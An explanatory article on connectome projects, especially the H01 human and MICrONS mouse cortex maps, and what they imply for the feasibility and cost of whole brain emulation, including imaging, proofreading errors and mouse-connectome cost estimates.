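# Mouse and human connectome projects and the feasibility of whole brain emulation

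## What is a connectome, and why would an emulation need one?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that join them. Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into software by scanning its structure in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model. Anatomists have finished connectomes of a roundworm and of the fruit fly. The largest maps in mammals each cover about one cubic millimetre, one of human cortex (H01, published in 2024) and one of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS, 2025). Whether such maps bring emulation closer depends on three separate tasks: taking the images, turning them into a correct wiring diagram, and making a model that behaves like the brain.

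Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals through another fibre, the axon, which also branches and may run a long way. A synapse is the specialised contact where a signal passes from one neuron to the next. Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Minds* that in many animals a neuron receives signals from thousands of partners and sends signals to thousands. These partners are often far apart. Anatomists have drawn neurons since the nineteenth century, but they chose which pathways to illustrate, whereas a connectome has to include every connection.

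### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, carried it over to brains. On their account a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some suitable level of description. They give a stricter version too. Suppose a brain has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O through a function g:

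x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F and f are also the same rule, apart from how their states are labelled. Probably no model could even simulate a brain in this literal sense, because brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original brain might have.

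Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary can reproduce the writer's style and opinions quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a model can match the text perfectly without reproducing anything of that brain.

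How much must a model reproduce before it counts as an emulation? The web summary of the same work, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), lists these minimum conditions:

- it covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses constrains it;
- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- it models each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a single unit that sums its inputs and fires, with no internal geometry;
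- it runs at the time scale on which neurons fire.

The full report sets the cut-off for "whole brain" at 90% of neurons, while the summary sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets the conditions is only a candidate. Whether it predicts the real brain's activity well is a separate question, which the report calls faithfulness. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a higher bar for a "biologically faithful emulation", adding neurons with several internal compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical modulators and a virtual body. There is no official definition, so a claim to have "emulated" a brain means little unless readers know which criteria its makers used.

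On either list, an emulation needs a connectome because of how emulation is defined. A simulation can use any internal structure that produces the right outputs, but an emulation has to reproduce the rule by which the brain's own state changes, and much of that rule is which cells affect which others. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or in what manner each cell responds. Modellers look for that information in recordings from the living animal, such as calcium imaging, which tracks neurons' firing through a fluorescent signal, and in molecular annotation, which adds receptors, ion channels and other proteins to the diagram.

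This route is attractive because it might not require anyone to understand how the brain computes. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that it would be enough to have a database of all the necessary low-level information about a particular brain and to know the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. Someone could know how a patch of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. For example, if rhythmic activity across many neurons binds the features of an object into one percept, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders did not know about it.

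One condition of the hypothesis is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which the particulars no longer matter, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap placed it between networks of spiking neurons and models that track the chemistry inside each compartment of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom also grant that some understanding of brain function is necessary, since researchers must know which data to collect and how to test the result.

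### From brain to wiring diagram

Making a connectome of a whole brain begins with killing the animal. Technicians perfuse the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal. The stain marks the membranes that separate cells.

The next step is to slice the tissue. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than roughly 250 nanometres sideways and 550 in depth, so a bundle of thin axons appears as a single smear. Electron microscopy, which forms images with electrons, is sharp enough, but the slices must still be thin. To follow one fibre through a tangle, a tracer must tell it apart from the fibres beside, above and below it, and in a thick slice these would overlap in the same image. Jain and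 Lichtman describe cutting very thin slices as the easiest way to avoid this overlap, and Zanichelli and colleagues give typical thicknesses of 30 to 100 nanometres for sections imaged with a beam that passes through them. The Oxford workshop had chosen a similar resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres within the slice and 50 between slices.

Some laboratories image the top surface of a solid block of tissue before cutting it, then shave or burn off a thin layer and image the fresh surface underneath. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its fine structure without an electron microscope. A brain cannot survive any of these methods, and the cutting methods allow no second attempt at a section that tears or goes missing. The resulting map also shows the connections at only one moment, although a living brain forms and loses them all the time. To match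 a brain's wiring to its activity, researchers have to record the activity before they map the wiring.

*Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* reports on a piece of mouse brain one millimetre square and less than a tenth of a millimetre deep. Researchers cut it into 2,048 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, and lost 39 of them. The largest gap was five consecutive sections, or 225 nanometres, more than four times the width of the thinnest axons. A fibre that enters such a gap at a slant can come out in a different position, next to several others that look just like it.

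After imaging, software aligns the pictures and stacks them into a volume. Zanichelli and colleagues name misalignment as a dominant cause of later errors. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, software must align 50,000 of them to capture a single axon one millimetre long. The volume is then segmented, or automatically divided into separate cells. Neural networks trained on human-labelled examples predict which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same cell.

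Other software finds the synapses. An axon and a dendrite can touch without forming one, and *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex*, a review of methods, warns that closeness is an unreliable sign of a connection. Identifying a synapse definitively requires seeing the release site on one side and the thickened membrane facing it on the other, and only electron microscopy shows both unambiguously. Once the cells and synapses are identified, the images can be reduced to a wiring diagram, which lists which neurons connect to which and at how many places.

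### Split and merge errors

The list will contain mistakes, which *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) attributes to missing or damaged slices, uneven staining, distortion, and faults in the segmentation software. These include split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different cells.

In a hypothetical circuit of five neurons, A's axon synapses onto C and, further along, onto D. B's axon runs close to A's and synapses onto E. A missing slice could cut the traced axon of A between C and D, or a smudge in the stain could merge it with B's.

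| | Connections in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Correct | A→C, A→D, B→E |
| After one split error | A→C, B→E, and an unowned fragment→D |
| After one merge error | (A+B)→C, (A+B)→D, (A+B)→E |

The split removes a real connection, because D now receives input from a fragment that belongs to no known cell. The merge creates three false connections, from A to E and from B to C and D. In a model built on the merged diagram, a signal arriving at A would reach E by a route that never existed in the animal. If A and B each had 1,000 separate targets, a more realistic number, merging them would add 2,000 false connections. A split loses only the connections beyond the break, though a break close to the cell body loses nearly all of the neuron's outputs.

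Such errors are common in raw segmentations. In the hippocampus study, the software traced the longer axons for an average of 108 micrometres between errors, or about nine errors per millimetre.

Proofreading means finding and correcting these mistakes, so far largely by hand. Proofreaders don't try to verify everything, a goal that *Autoproof* (2025) describes as intractable at this scale. They first cut apart false merges, then accept or reject joins between pairs of fragments that the software nearly joined. Last, they attach leftover fragments to their parent cells, starting with the fragments that carry the most synapses, since these matter most to the diagram. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) calls proofreading the dominant cost of the whole pipeline. Proofreading the first complete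 fruit fly brain, of a female, took an estimated 33 person-years.

### From worm to human

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The worm has about 300 neurons. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, had too little memory for the job, so they traced each cell across printed micrographs with coloured pens, combining sections from several animals. The work took a decade or more.

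In September 2026 a consortium published a map of the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with the brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck. Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, describes it as the largest brain map to date. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

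| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Largest map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | 0.04 (brain only) | whole central nervous system |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460, often rounded to 500 | about 1 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | about 1 mm³ |

The number of neurons increases by roughly similar factors at each step: more than 500-fold from worm to fly, about 400-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. But a microscope has to cover the brain's volume, which increases more than 10,000-fold from fly to mouse, far more than from mouse to human. A mouse brain has about 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly brain. Its cells are larger and more elaborately branched, so there is more of each one to image and trace, and researchers report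 that mammalian neurons are considerably harder to proofread than those of flies.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare a scan of the human brain to a satellite map. At 20 nanometres per voxel, the scan would contain about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, roughly the number of pixels needed to photograph all the land on Earth at one pixel per square millimetre. A cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse brain and about a millionth of a human one.

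## What did the H01 and MICrONS scans achieve?

H01 is a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons removed it to reach diseased tissue in the hippocampus underneath. Hospitals normally discard such pieces, but they are one of the few sources of fresh human cortex, because doctors rarely biopsy the brain except to examine or remove a tumour. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues preserved the sample immediately, stained it with heavy metals and cut it into 5,019 sections averaging 33.9 nanometres thick (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024).

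The stacked sections form a slab about 3 millimetres long, 2 millimetres wide and 170 micrometres thick. Its volume is 1.05 cubic millimetres after correcting for how much the knife compressed the tissue. An electron microscope with 61 parallel beams imaged each section at 4 nanometres per pixel. The raw images take up 1.8 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the aligned volume takes up 1.4 petabytes.

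The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues cannot rule out that years of epilepsy, or the drugs for it, altered its finest structure. They found some very large dendritic spines (the small knobs on which many synapses sit), axon swellings full of unusual material, and a few axons coiled into whorls. These might be signs of disease or rare features of healthy cortex that nobody had looked closely enough to see. Samples from patients with other conditions would help settle the question, but this kind of surgery is unlikely ever to supply fresh tissue from a healthy person.

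### Cells and strong connections in H01

The slab contains about 57,000 cells, of which 16,087 are neurons. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumber neurons two to one, and most of the remaining cells belong to blood vessels. Neuron density is about a third lower than earlier estimates for human temporal cortex, and nearly ten times lower than in comparable mouse cortex. A cubic millimetre of human tissue therefore yields far fewer neurons than the same volume of mouse tissue for the same amount of imaging.

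Software detected about 150 million synapses in H01. An axon that connects to a neuron makes just one synapse on it in 96.5% of cases. About 3% of connections have two synapses, and fewer than one in a thousand have four or more. Yet among the 2,743 neurons with the fullest set of inputs, 39% received seven or more synapses from at least one axon.

These counts came from an uncorrected segmentation, so the researchers proofread one case by hand. The software had counted at least 19 synapses from one neuron onto a nearby inhibitory cell, one that makes its targets less likely to fire. After proofreading, the neuron's strongest connection had 53 synapses. Of its 397 other partners, 387 received four or fewer. A second neuron close by had one connection of 30 synapses and another of 13.

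To test whether such strong pairs could arise by chance, given how many axons and dendrites cross in cortex, Shapson-Coe and colleagues built a model that kept each axon's real path and number of synapses but placed those synapses at random on any dendrite within reach. Strong pairs were much rarer in the model than in the tissue. Nobody yet knows what the strong pairs do. Because of them, the wiring diagram for an emulation has to record how many synapses join each pair of cells, since a yes-or-no list of connections would not distinguish the 53-synapse connection from any other.

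The team also noticed a pattern among 876 "triangular" neurons in the deep layers, each with one especially large dendrite at its base. In more than three-quarters of them, that dendrite points in one of two opposite directions, and the large dendrites of neighbouring neurons tend to point the same way. The function of this arrangement is also unknown.

### Errors in the human map

The segmentation software first divided the images into small fragments, then joined these into larger pieces of cells. Nearly all the merge errors, in which the software joined two cells by mistake, arose in the second stage. The 104 cells that researchers later proofread consisted of 365,404 fragments, or about 3,500 per cell, and only 13 of those fragments contained a merge error.

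How readily should it join them? A permissive setting produces longer axons, but more of them run into a neighbouring cell. A cautious setting leaves more cells in pieces. Shapson-Coe and colleagues released one version of each kind, named c2 and c3, and counted the corrections that each needed:

| Average corrections per cell | Merge errors | Split errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 (joins readily) | 400 | 238 | 638 |
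| c3 (joins cautiously) | 257 | 504 | 761 |

The counts leave out dendritic spines. Although c3 needs about 120 more corrections per cell, the researchers used it in all their analyses and as the starting point for further proofreading. A likely reason is that merges damage a wiring diagram more than splits do. If the 104 cells are typical, correcting every neuron in H01 would take more than 10 million edits with either version. Shapson-Coe and colleagues consider that infeasible for a single laboratory and have put the data online so anyone can apply to help.

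The software also missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones. About 3% of its detections were false, and it confused the two types in roughly one case in seven. Correcting the totals statistically raised the inhibitory share from 26% to 33%. But this correction can't show where the missing synapses are, so a model built directly on the detected ones would have too little inhibition.

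Proofreading cannot recover the branches that were cut off because the slab is so thin. The team wanted all six layers of the cortex, which is about 3 millimetres deep in humans, but the speed of sectioning and imaging limited how thick the sample could be. They aligned the slab with the cortex's main vertical fibres, so many of those remain intact, but axons also branch sideways. A neuron in the middle of the slab is only 85 micrometres from either face, and any branch that extends farther than that towards a face is cut off. In the mouse scan, excitatory axons run for up to 18.9 millimetres inside the imaged block alone. Most of H01's neurons have therefore lost much of their output, and many of the axons that contact them belong to cells outside the slab.

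### Recording a mouse before slicing its brain

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" along with the firing of all its neurons. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) presents its dataset as a first draft of both. The project took seven years, according to the MICrONS Explorer web page *Publications from the MICrONS Datasets*.

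Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine first used calcium imaging to record a mouse's excitatory neurons while it watched film clips, sports footage, journeys through a virtual world and artificial patterns. The mouse's head was held still and its feet were on a treadmill. In 14 sessions of roughly 84 minutes each, over about a week, they recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas. No single session covered all of these neurons, so the data do not show what they were all doing at the same moment. The fluorescent signal is also too slow to resolve every individual firing, and the researchers did not record inhibitory neurons.

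The mouse then went to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where a team removed the recorded piece of cortex and cut it into 27,972 sections, each nominally 40 nanometres thick. The cutting machine averaged one section every 37 seconds, and people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several sections in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then took about six months, or roughly two and a half microscope-years, to photograph 26,652 of the sections, producing 2 petabytes of raw images.

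The consortium built its map from the best 800 micrometres of the stack. About 0.1% of those sections are missing, a far smaller loss than in the hippocampus study, and no two missing sections are adjacent. A change of knife partway through the cutting split the map into two parts, which software segmented separately. All the proofreading has been in the larger part, which holds about 65% of the sections.

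### How much of the mouse map is correct?

The whole volume contains over 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses. In tests against 8,611 hand-marked synapses, the software found 89% of the real ones, and 96% of its detections were correct. Dendrites are thick enough for the software to trace well, and when it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron's dendrites, it was right 99% of the time.

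Axons are thinner, and the software did much worse on them. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* advises researchers not to trust any connections of an unproofread axon. For most neurons, then, the map shows where the incoming synapses are but doesn't reliably show which cells they come from.

By September 2024 the larger part had undergone 1,046,656 edits, some of which repaired gross errors. The raw segmentation had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. Proofreaders and error-finding software have since separated almost all of them, leaving 84,035 individual neurons. Of these, 1,433 (about 1.7%) had proofread axons. Proofreaders had removed the false merges from all of these axons but had extended some much farther than others, so not all of them were complete.

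The number is low because proofreading is laborious. An axon typically needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, so a single axon can take from a day to more than two weeks. One hope is to train software on past edits so that it can make future ones. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) assembles 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for this purpose.

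For example, one well-proofread neuron makes 1,412 synapses onto other cells. About three-quarters of these connect to an identifiable neuron, and the rest to loose fragments of dendrite. Only 365 connect to a neuron that the researchers have also matched to a recording.

The neurons that lit up in the living mouse had to be matched separately to cell bodies in the electron microscope images. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods, one guided by hand-placed landmarks and the other by the pattern of blood vessels, agreed on matches for 29,620 neurons. Those matches were the same as the experts' 89% of the time.

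Proofreading has continued, and MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* list three further releases, from January 2025 onwards, that extended the axons of 350, 250 and 250 cells. If none of these cells were among the earlier 1,433, the total would be about 2,300, still under 3% of the neurons in the larger part. The latest release, dated 27 June 2026 (MICrONS Explorer, 2026), gives no new total. It adds more neurons, as well as axons that probably come from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the eyes.

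### A network that predicts activity from video

With so few minutes of recording per neuron, it is hard to measure how similar two neurons' responses are. Each session repeated only one minute of natural film, which the mouse saw ten times. To get round this, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video on the screen and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

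They first trained the shared core of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to the MICrONS mouse, using about 42 minutes of its data per session. The fitted network represents each neuron as a location on the screen and 512 weights, which set how strongly the neuron responds to each visual feature the core has learned to detect.

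Wang and colleagues tested the network's predictions on videos left out of training. A score of 1 would mean the predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allows. For the typical neuron, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for networks trained on the MICrONS mouse alone. In other mice, the network also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as moving dots.

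This network, which researchers often call a "digital twin" of the mouse, is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, not an emulation. Wang and colleagues trained it on recordings alone, with no information from the electron microscope. Its internal layers are standard machine-learning components and do not correspond to the mouse's own circuits. It covers only parts of the visual system, in an animal that is passively watching a screen.

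The network also captured some information about anatomy. From a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier could correctly identify which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32% of the time, against 9% by chance. However, this infers structure from activity, while an emulation needs to predict activity from structure. A later section discusses whether wiring is enough to do that.

### Neurons that respond alike tend to connect

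In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Fahey and colleagues used the network to test the old idea that cortical neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. They ran the network on 250 new ten-second clips and measured how closely the predicted responses of each pair of neurons rose and fell together.

A simple comparison of connected and unconnected pairs would mislead, because cells that respond alike may just lie closer together and so have more chances to connect. Ding and colleagues therefore took 148 neurons with proofread axons and compared three groups of cells for each:

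- its actual targets, 4,811 neurons in all;
- near misses, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse;
- other neurons in the same region that the axon never approached.

On average, the cells that a neuron formed synapses with responded most like it, those its axon passed close to without connecting responded less like it, and the remaining cells least. So an axon tends to grow among similar cells and then to form synapses with the more similar cells within its reach. This held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. Synapses were sparse even where axons and dendrites ran close together. Within the primary visual cortex, there was about one for every 0.9 millimetres of dendrite within an axon's reach.

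Ding and colleagues separated the visual features a neuron responds to from the part of the screen it responds to. Both were related to the paths that axons took, but only the features predicted which nearby cells received a synapse.

The measure of similarity came from a trained network, so the result might have been an artefact of that network, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with directly recorded responses. Some of the effects are very small. Similar pairs also had larger synapses, for example, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. The analysis did not reproduce an earlier finding that connected neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex prefer more similar edge orientations than unconnected ones, perhaps because most cells in that patch prefer similar orientations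 anyway.

The evidence comes from one mouse, and from neurons that proofreaders chose partly because they responded well to the videos. It also doesn't show whether similar neurons connect because they are often active together or respond alike because they are connected. Brain modelers can use the rule to check whether a wiring diagram is realistic, but because it is an average over thousands of pairs, they can't use it to determine the particular connections that proofreaders have not yet traced.

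### What neither dataset contains

| | H01 | MICrONS |
|---|---|---|
| Source | one patient's temporal cortex | four visual areas of one mouse |
| Shape (mm) | about 3 × 2 × 0.17 | about 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 |
| Sections cut | 5,019 | 27,972 |
| Raw images | 1.8 petabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Cells | about 57,000 | over 200,000 |
| Synapses detected | 150 million | 524 million |
| Proofread neurons at publication | 104 | 1,433 (axons, to varying extents) |
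| Activity recordings | none | about 75,000 neurons, 15,439 matched by hand |

The MICrONS block is nearly cubic, so it keeps far more local circuitry intact than H01's slab does, and only the MICrONS data can be used to relate wiring to activity. Neither scan covers a complete area of cortex or provides a finished connectome of the cubic millimetre it does cover. Many of the axons in both come from cells outside the scanned volume, whose identity and activity are unknown.

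Even perfect proofreading would leave some information missing from both maps. Neurons also communicate through gap junctions, channels that pass electrical current directly from one cell to another, and the MICrONS images are not sharp enough to show these unambiguously, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Introduction*. H01's images have the same pixel size. Heavy-metal staining does not identify particular proteins, so neither map comes with molecular annotation. The MICrONS Consortium has inferred likely molecular types for some inhibitory neurons by comparing their shapes with those of cells whose gene activity other experiments had measured, but this does not measure the proteins at their synapses.

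A second brain could not fill the gaps either. No cell in one mouse's cortex has an exact counterpart in another's. Flies are different because many of their neuron types consist of a single matching pair, one on each side of the brain, so researchers can apply a map of one fly's brain to another. Nobody has yet measured how much the fine wiring of human cortex differs between people. Shapson-Coe and colleagues note that even in genetically identical roundworms, about 40% of the connections between neurons differ from one worm to another.

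## What would a whole mouse brain connectome cost, and how long would it take?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. In 2023, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* set a goal of completing a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. With 2023 technology, proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years and require more time and money than any other step.

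The dollar figures usually reach readers second-hand, and the accounts differ. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives them as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* has about 15 years and $10 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", apparently from the same report. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's figures stage by stage:

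| Stage | Yearly cost and duration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Aligning and segmenting the images | $400 million for 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $2 billion for 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

The figures in the proofreading row are inconsistent. Spending $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years would total $14–30 billion, but the listed total is $7–21 billion, which implies an average of $1–1.4 billion a year. Payne's total matches Schons's, so the yearly figure is probably wrong, unless it refers to peak spending.

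Payne also writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. If the other stages cost $1.1 billion, proofreading's share is 86% when it costs $7 billion and only just reaches 95% when it costs $21 billion. The claim would hold across this whole range if alignment and segmentation were left out. Payne expects cloud storage of the raw images to cost $1 billion or more, and including that would put the share below 95% throughout. Proofreading is the largest expense in every case, but eliminating it would still leave a bill of $1–2 billion.

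By 2014, researchers already thought that electron microscopes could image a mouse brain for less than $100 million, and that tracing the axons made the total cost so high.

### Imaging 500 cubic millimetres

MICrONS took about 2.5 microscope-years to image each cubic millimetre. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take 1,250 microscope-years, or more than 60 years with 20 microscopes. The Wellcome plan allows 100 microscope-years, which assumes imaging about twelve times faster.

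That is optimistic but not unreasonable. The newest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that sample changes and other interruptions reduce the long-run average to 100–200 million. Twenty machines would take about four years to scan a mouse brain in 10-nanometre voxels at the higher average rate, or about eight years at the lower one. Elsewhere in the same report, they estimate that a five-year scan would need 40 to 50 machines, or 200–250 microscope-years.

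A budget of $200–300 million for 20 microscopes is $10–15 million each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced machine costs $0.5–10 million to buy and about the same again to maintain over three to five years, so the budget is plausible if the machines rarely stop. But they also give costs of $1,000–5,000 an hour, depending on how much of the time a machine is working. At those rates, the same 100 microscope-years would cost $0.9–4.4 billion.

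The scan would contain about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At one byte per voxel that is 500 petabytes, the figure Schons reports, and at two bytes it is an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes. Multiplying MICrONS's 2 petabytes of raw images by 500 also gives an exabyte. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to reconstruct, which could reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. Using 25-nanometre voxels would reduce the exabyte to 64 petabytes even without compression, but researchers usually ask for 10 to 20 nanometres to see synapses properly.

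### Three hours per neuron

Spending 100,000 person-years on proofreading 70 million neurons works out to just under three hours per neuron, which would cost $100–300 at Wellcome's prices. Those three hours are five to six times as long as proofreaders spent on each neuron of the male fruit fly. Finishing in 15 years would require about 6,700 full-time workers.

Three hours per neuron may not be enough. T. Macrina, a co-founder of the reconstruction company Zetta AI, told Zanichelli and colleagues that it takes about 40 hours to proofread the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell's axon in the MICrONS data. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and among the hardest to trace. If every neuron in the brain took 40 hours, proofreading would take 1.4 million person-years. The true average must be lower, because many neurons, such as the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum,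 are much simpler. But the 40 hours don't include the axon's more distant parts, and some pyramidal axons run from one end of the brain to the other.

The cost of proofreading depends as much on wages as on hours. Macrina's 40 hours cost $400 because the estimate assumes outsourced proofreaders paid $10 an hour. Wellcome's totals imply $35–105 an hour. At $10 an hour, its 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion instead of $7–21 billion, even with the same technology. Different wage assumptions may explain some of the disagreement between published estimates.

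### Targets of $1 billion and $100 million

In their web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues use $1 billion as the budget at which a mouse connectome becomes feasible. That allows about $14 per neuron for everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading the map. Recent projects in small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

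Some forecasts go much lower:

| Estimate | Total | Per neuron | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, as Schons reports it | $7–21 billion | $100–300 | manual proofreading with 2023 tools |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | $1 billion | $14 | a budget threshold, not a forecast |
| Schons | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | $1.40 upwards | almost fully automatic proofreading |
| Payne | about $80–220 million | $1–3 | barcodes, expansion microscopy and cheaper software |

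Schons writes that recent advances offer a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay estimates that the first one would cost "low hundreds of millions". Later connectomes would cost tens of millions because they could reuse the microscopes.

Payne forecasts a 100-fold cost reduction within five years of December 2024. The dollar range in the table applies that reduction to Payne's own version of the Wellcome costs. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops barcodes for neurons, and the roadmap invites partners to join the work. Zetta AI sells reconstruction, and Schons's essay argues for more investment in brain emulation. All three have reasons to be optimistic, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

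### Software that corrects its own maps

Google's PATHFINDER, described in a 2025 preprint, targets the largest cost. It first generates many possible ways to assemble fragments into neurons. A second neural network, which processes a larger region at once, then scores how plausible each assembled shape is. According to Schons, this network learned what real neurons look like, including how they branch and curve, from thousands that people had checked. It can therefore reject a join that would give a neuron an impossible shape, even if the two fragments seem to match where they touch.

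Google's researchers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed. Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. This is one twenty-seventh of Wellcome's estimate. The reduction is smaller than 84-fold because Google's comparison started from a slower speed than Wellcome had assumed.

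At Wellcome's implied wages, 3,700 person-years of proofreading would cost $260–780 million. Payne's figures for imaging, alignment and segmentation bring the total to $1.4–1.9 billion, excluding storage. If PATHFINDER's speed held across a whole brain, the cost would therefore be close to the $1 billion threshold but still far above $100 million. Alignment and segmentation, at $800 million, would cost at least as much as proofreading. Payne expects more efficient software to cut segmentation costs 10- to 100-fold.

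It might not hold, though. The test used high-quality images from a multi-beam microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the result still needs to be validated on other kinds of data. A scan 500 times the size of MICrONS would also have many more chances for missing sections and other defects.

Macrina reports a smaller gain. In a 1 × 1 × 0.1 millimetre piece of mouse hippocampus, better imaging and software made pyramidal axons five times faster to proofread. The same improvement in a new scan of cortex would reduce the cost of proofreading an axon from $400 to about $80, which is still more than five times what a $1 billion budget allows per neuron.

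### Barcodes and swollen tissue

Neighbouring axons are easy to confuse because they look alike in a grey image. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes them look different. Viruses carry the genes for 18 harmless marker proteins into the brain, and each infected neuron produces its own random combination, which works as a barcode. Researchers swell the tissue fivefold, stain it for a few of the proteins at a time and photograph it after every round. If an axon disappears into a damaged patch, software can look for the same barcode on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away.

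E11 Bio and its collaborators tested PRISM on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with PRISM's barcodes than with conventional single-colour images.

Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations. In a brain of 70 million neurons, about 270 cells would share each combination, even if the viruses distributed them evenly. That might not matter much, since software can also use a cell's position, and Payne expects to reach millions or billions of combinations. Getting the viruses into every neuron looks harder. One of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the bloodstream. A neuron without a barcode still has to be traced by its shape. Barcodes would help most with long axons, but they can be fainter at the far end of an axon than in the cell body.

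Payne plans to increase the imaged volume about tenfold every year. At that rate, the volume would grow from 0.01 cubic millimetres at the end of 2024 to one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 and a whole mouse brain in the second half of 2029.

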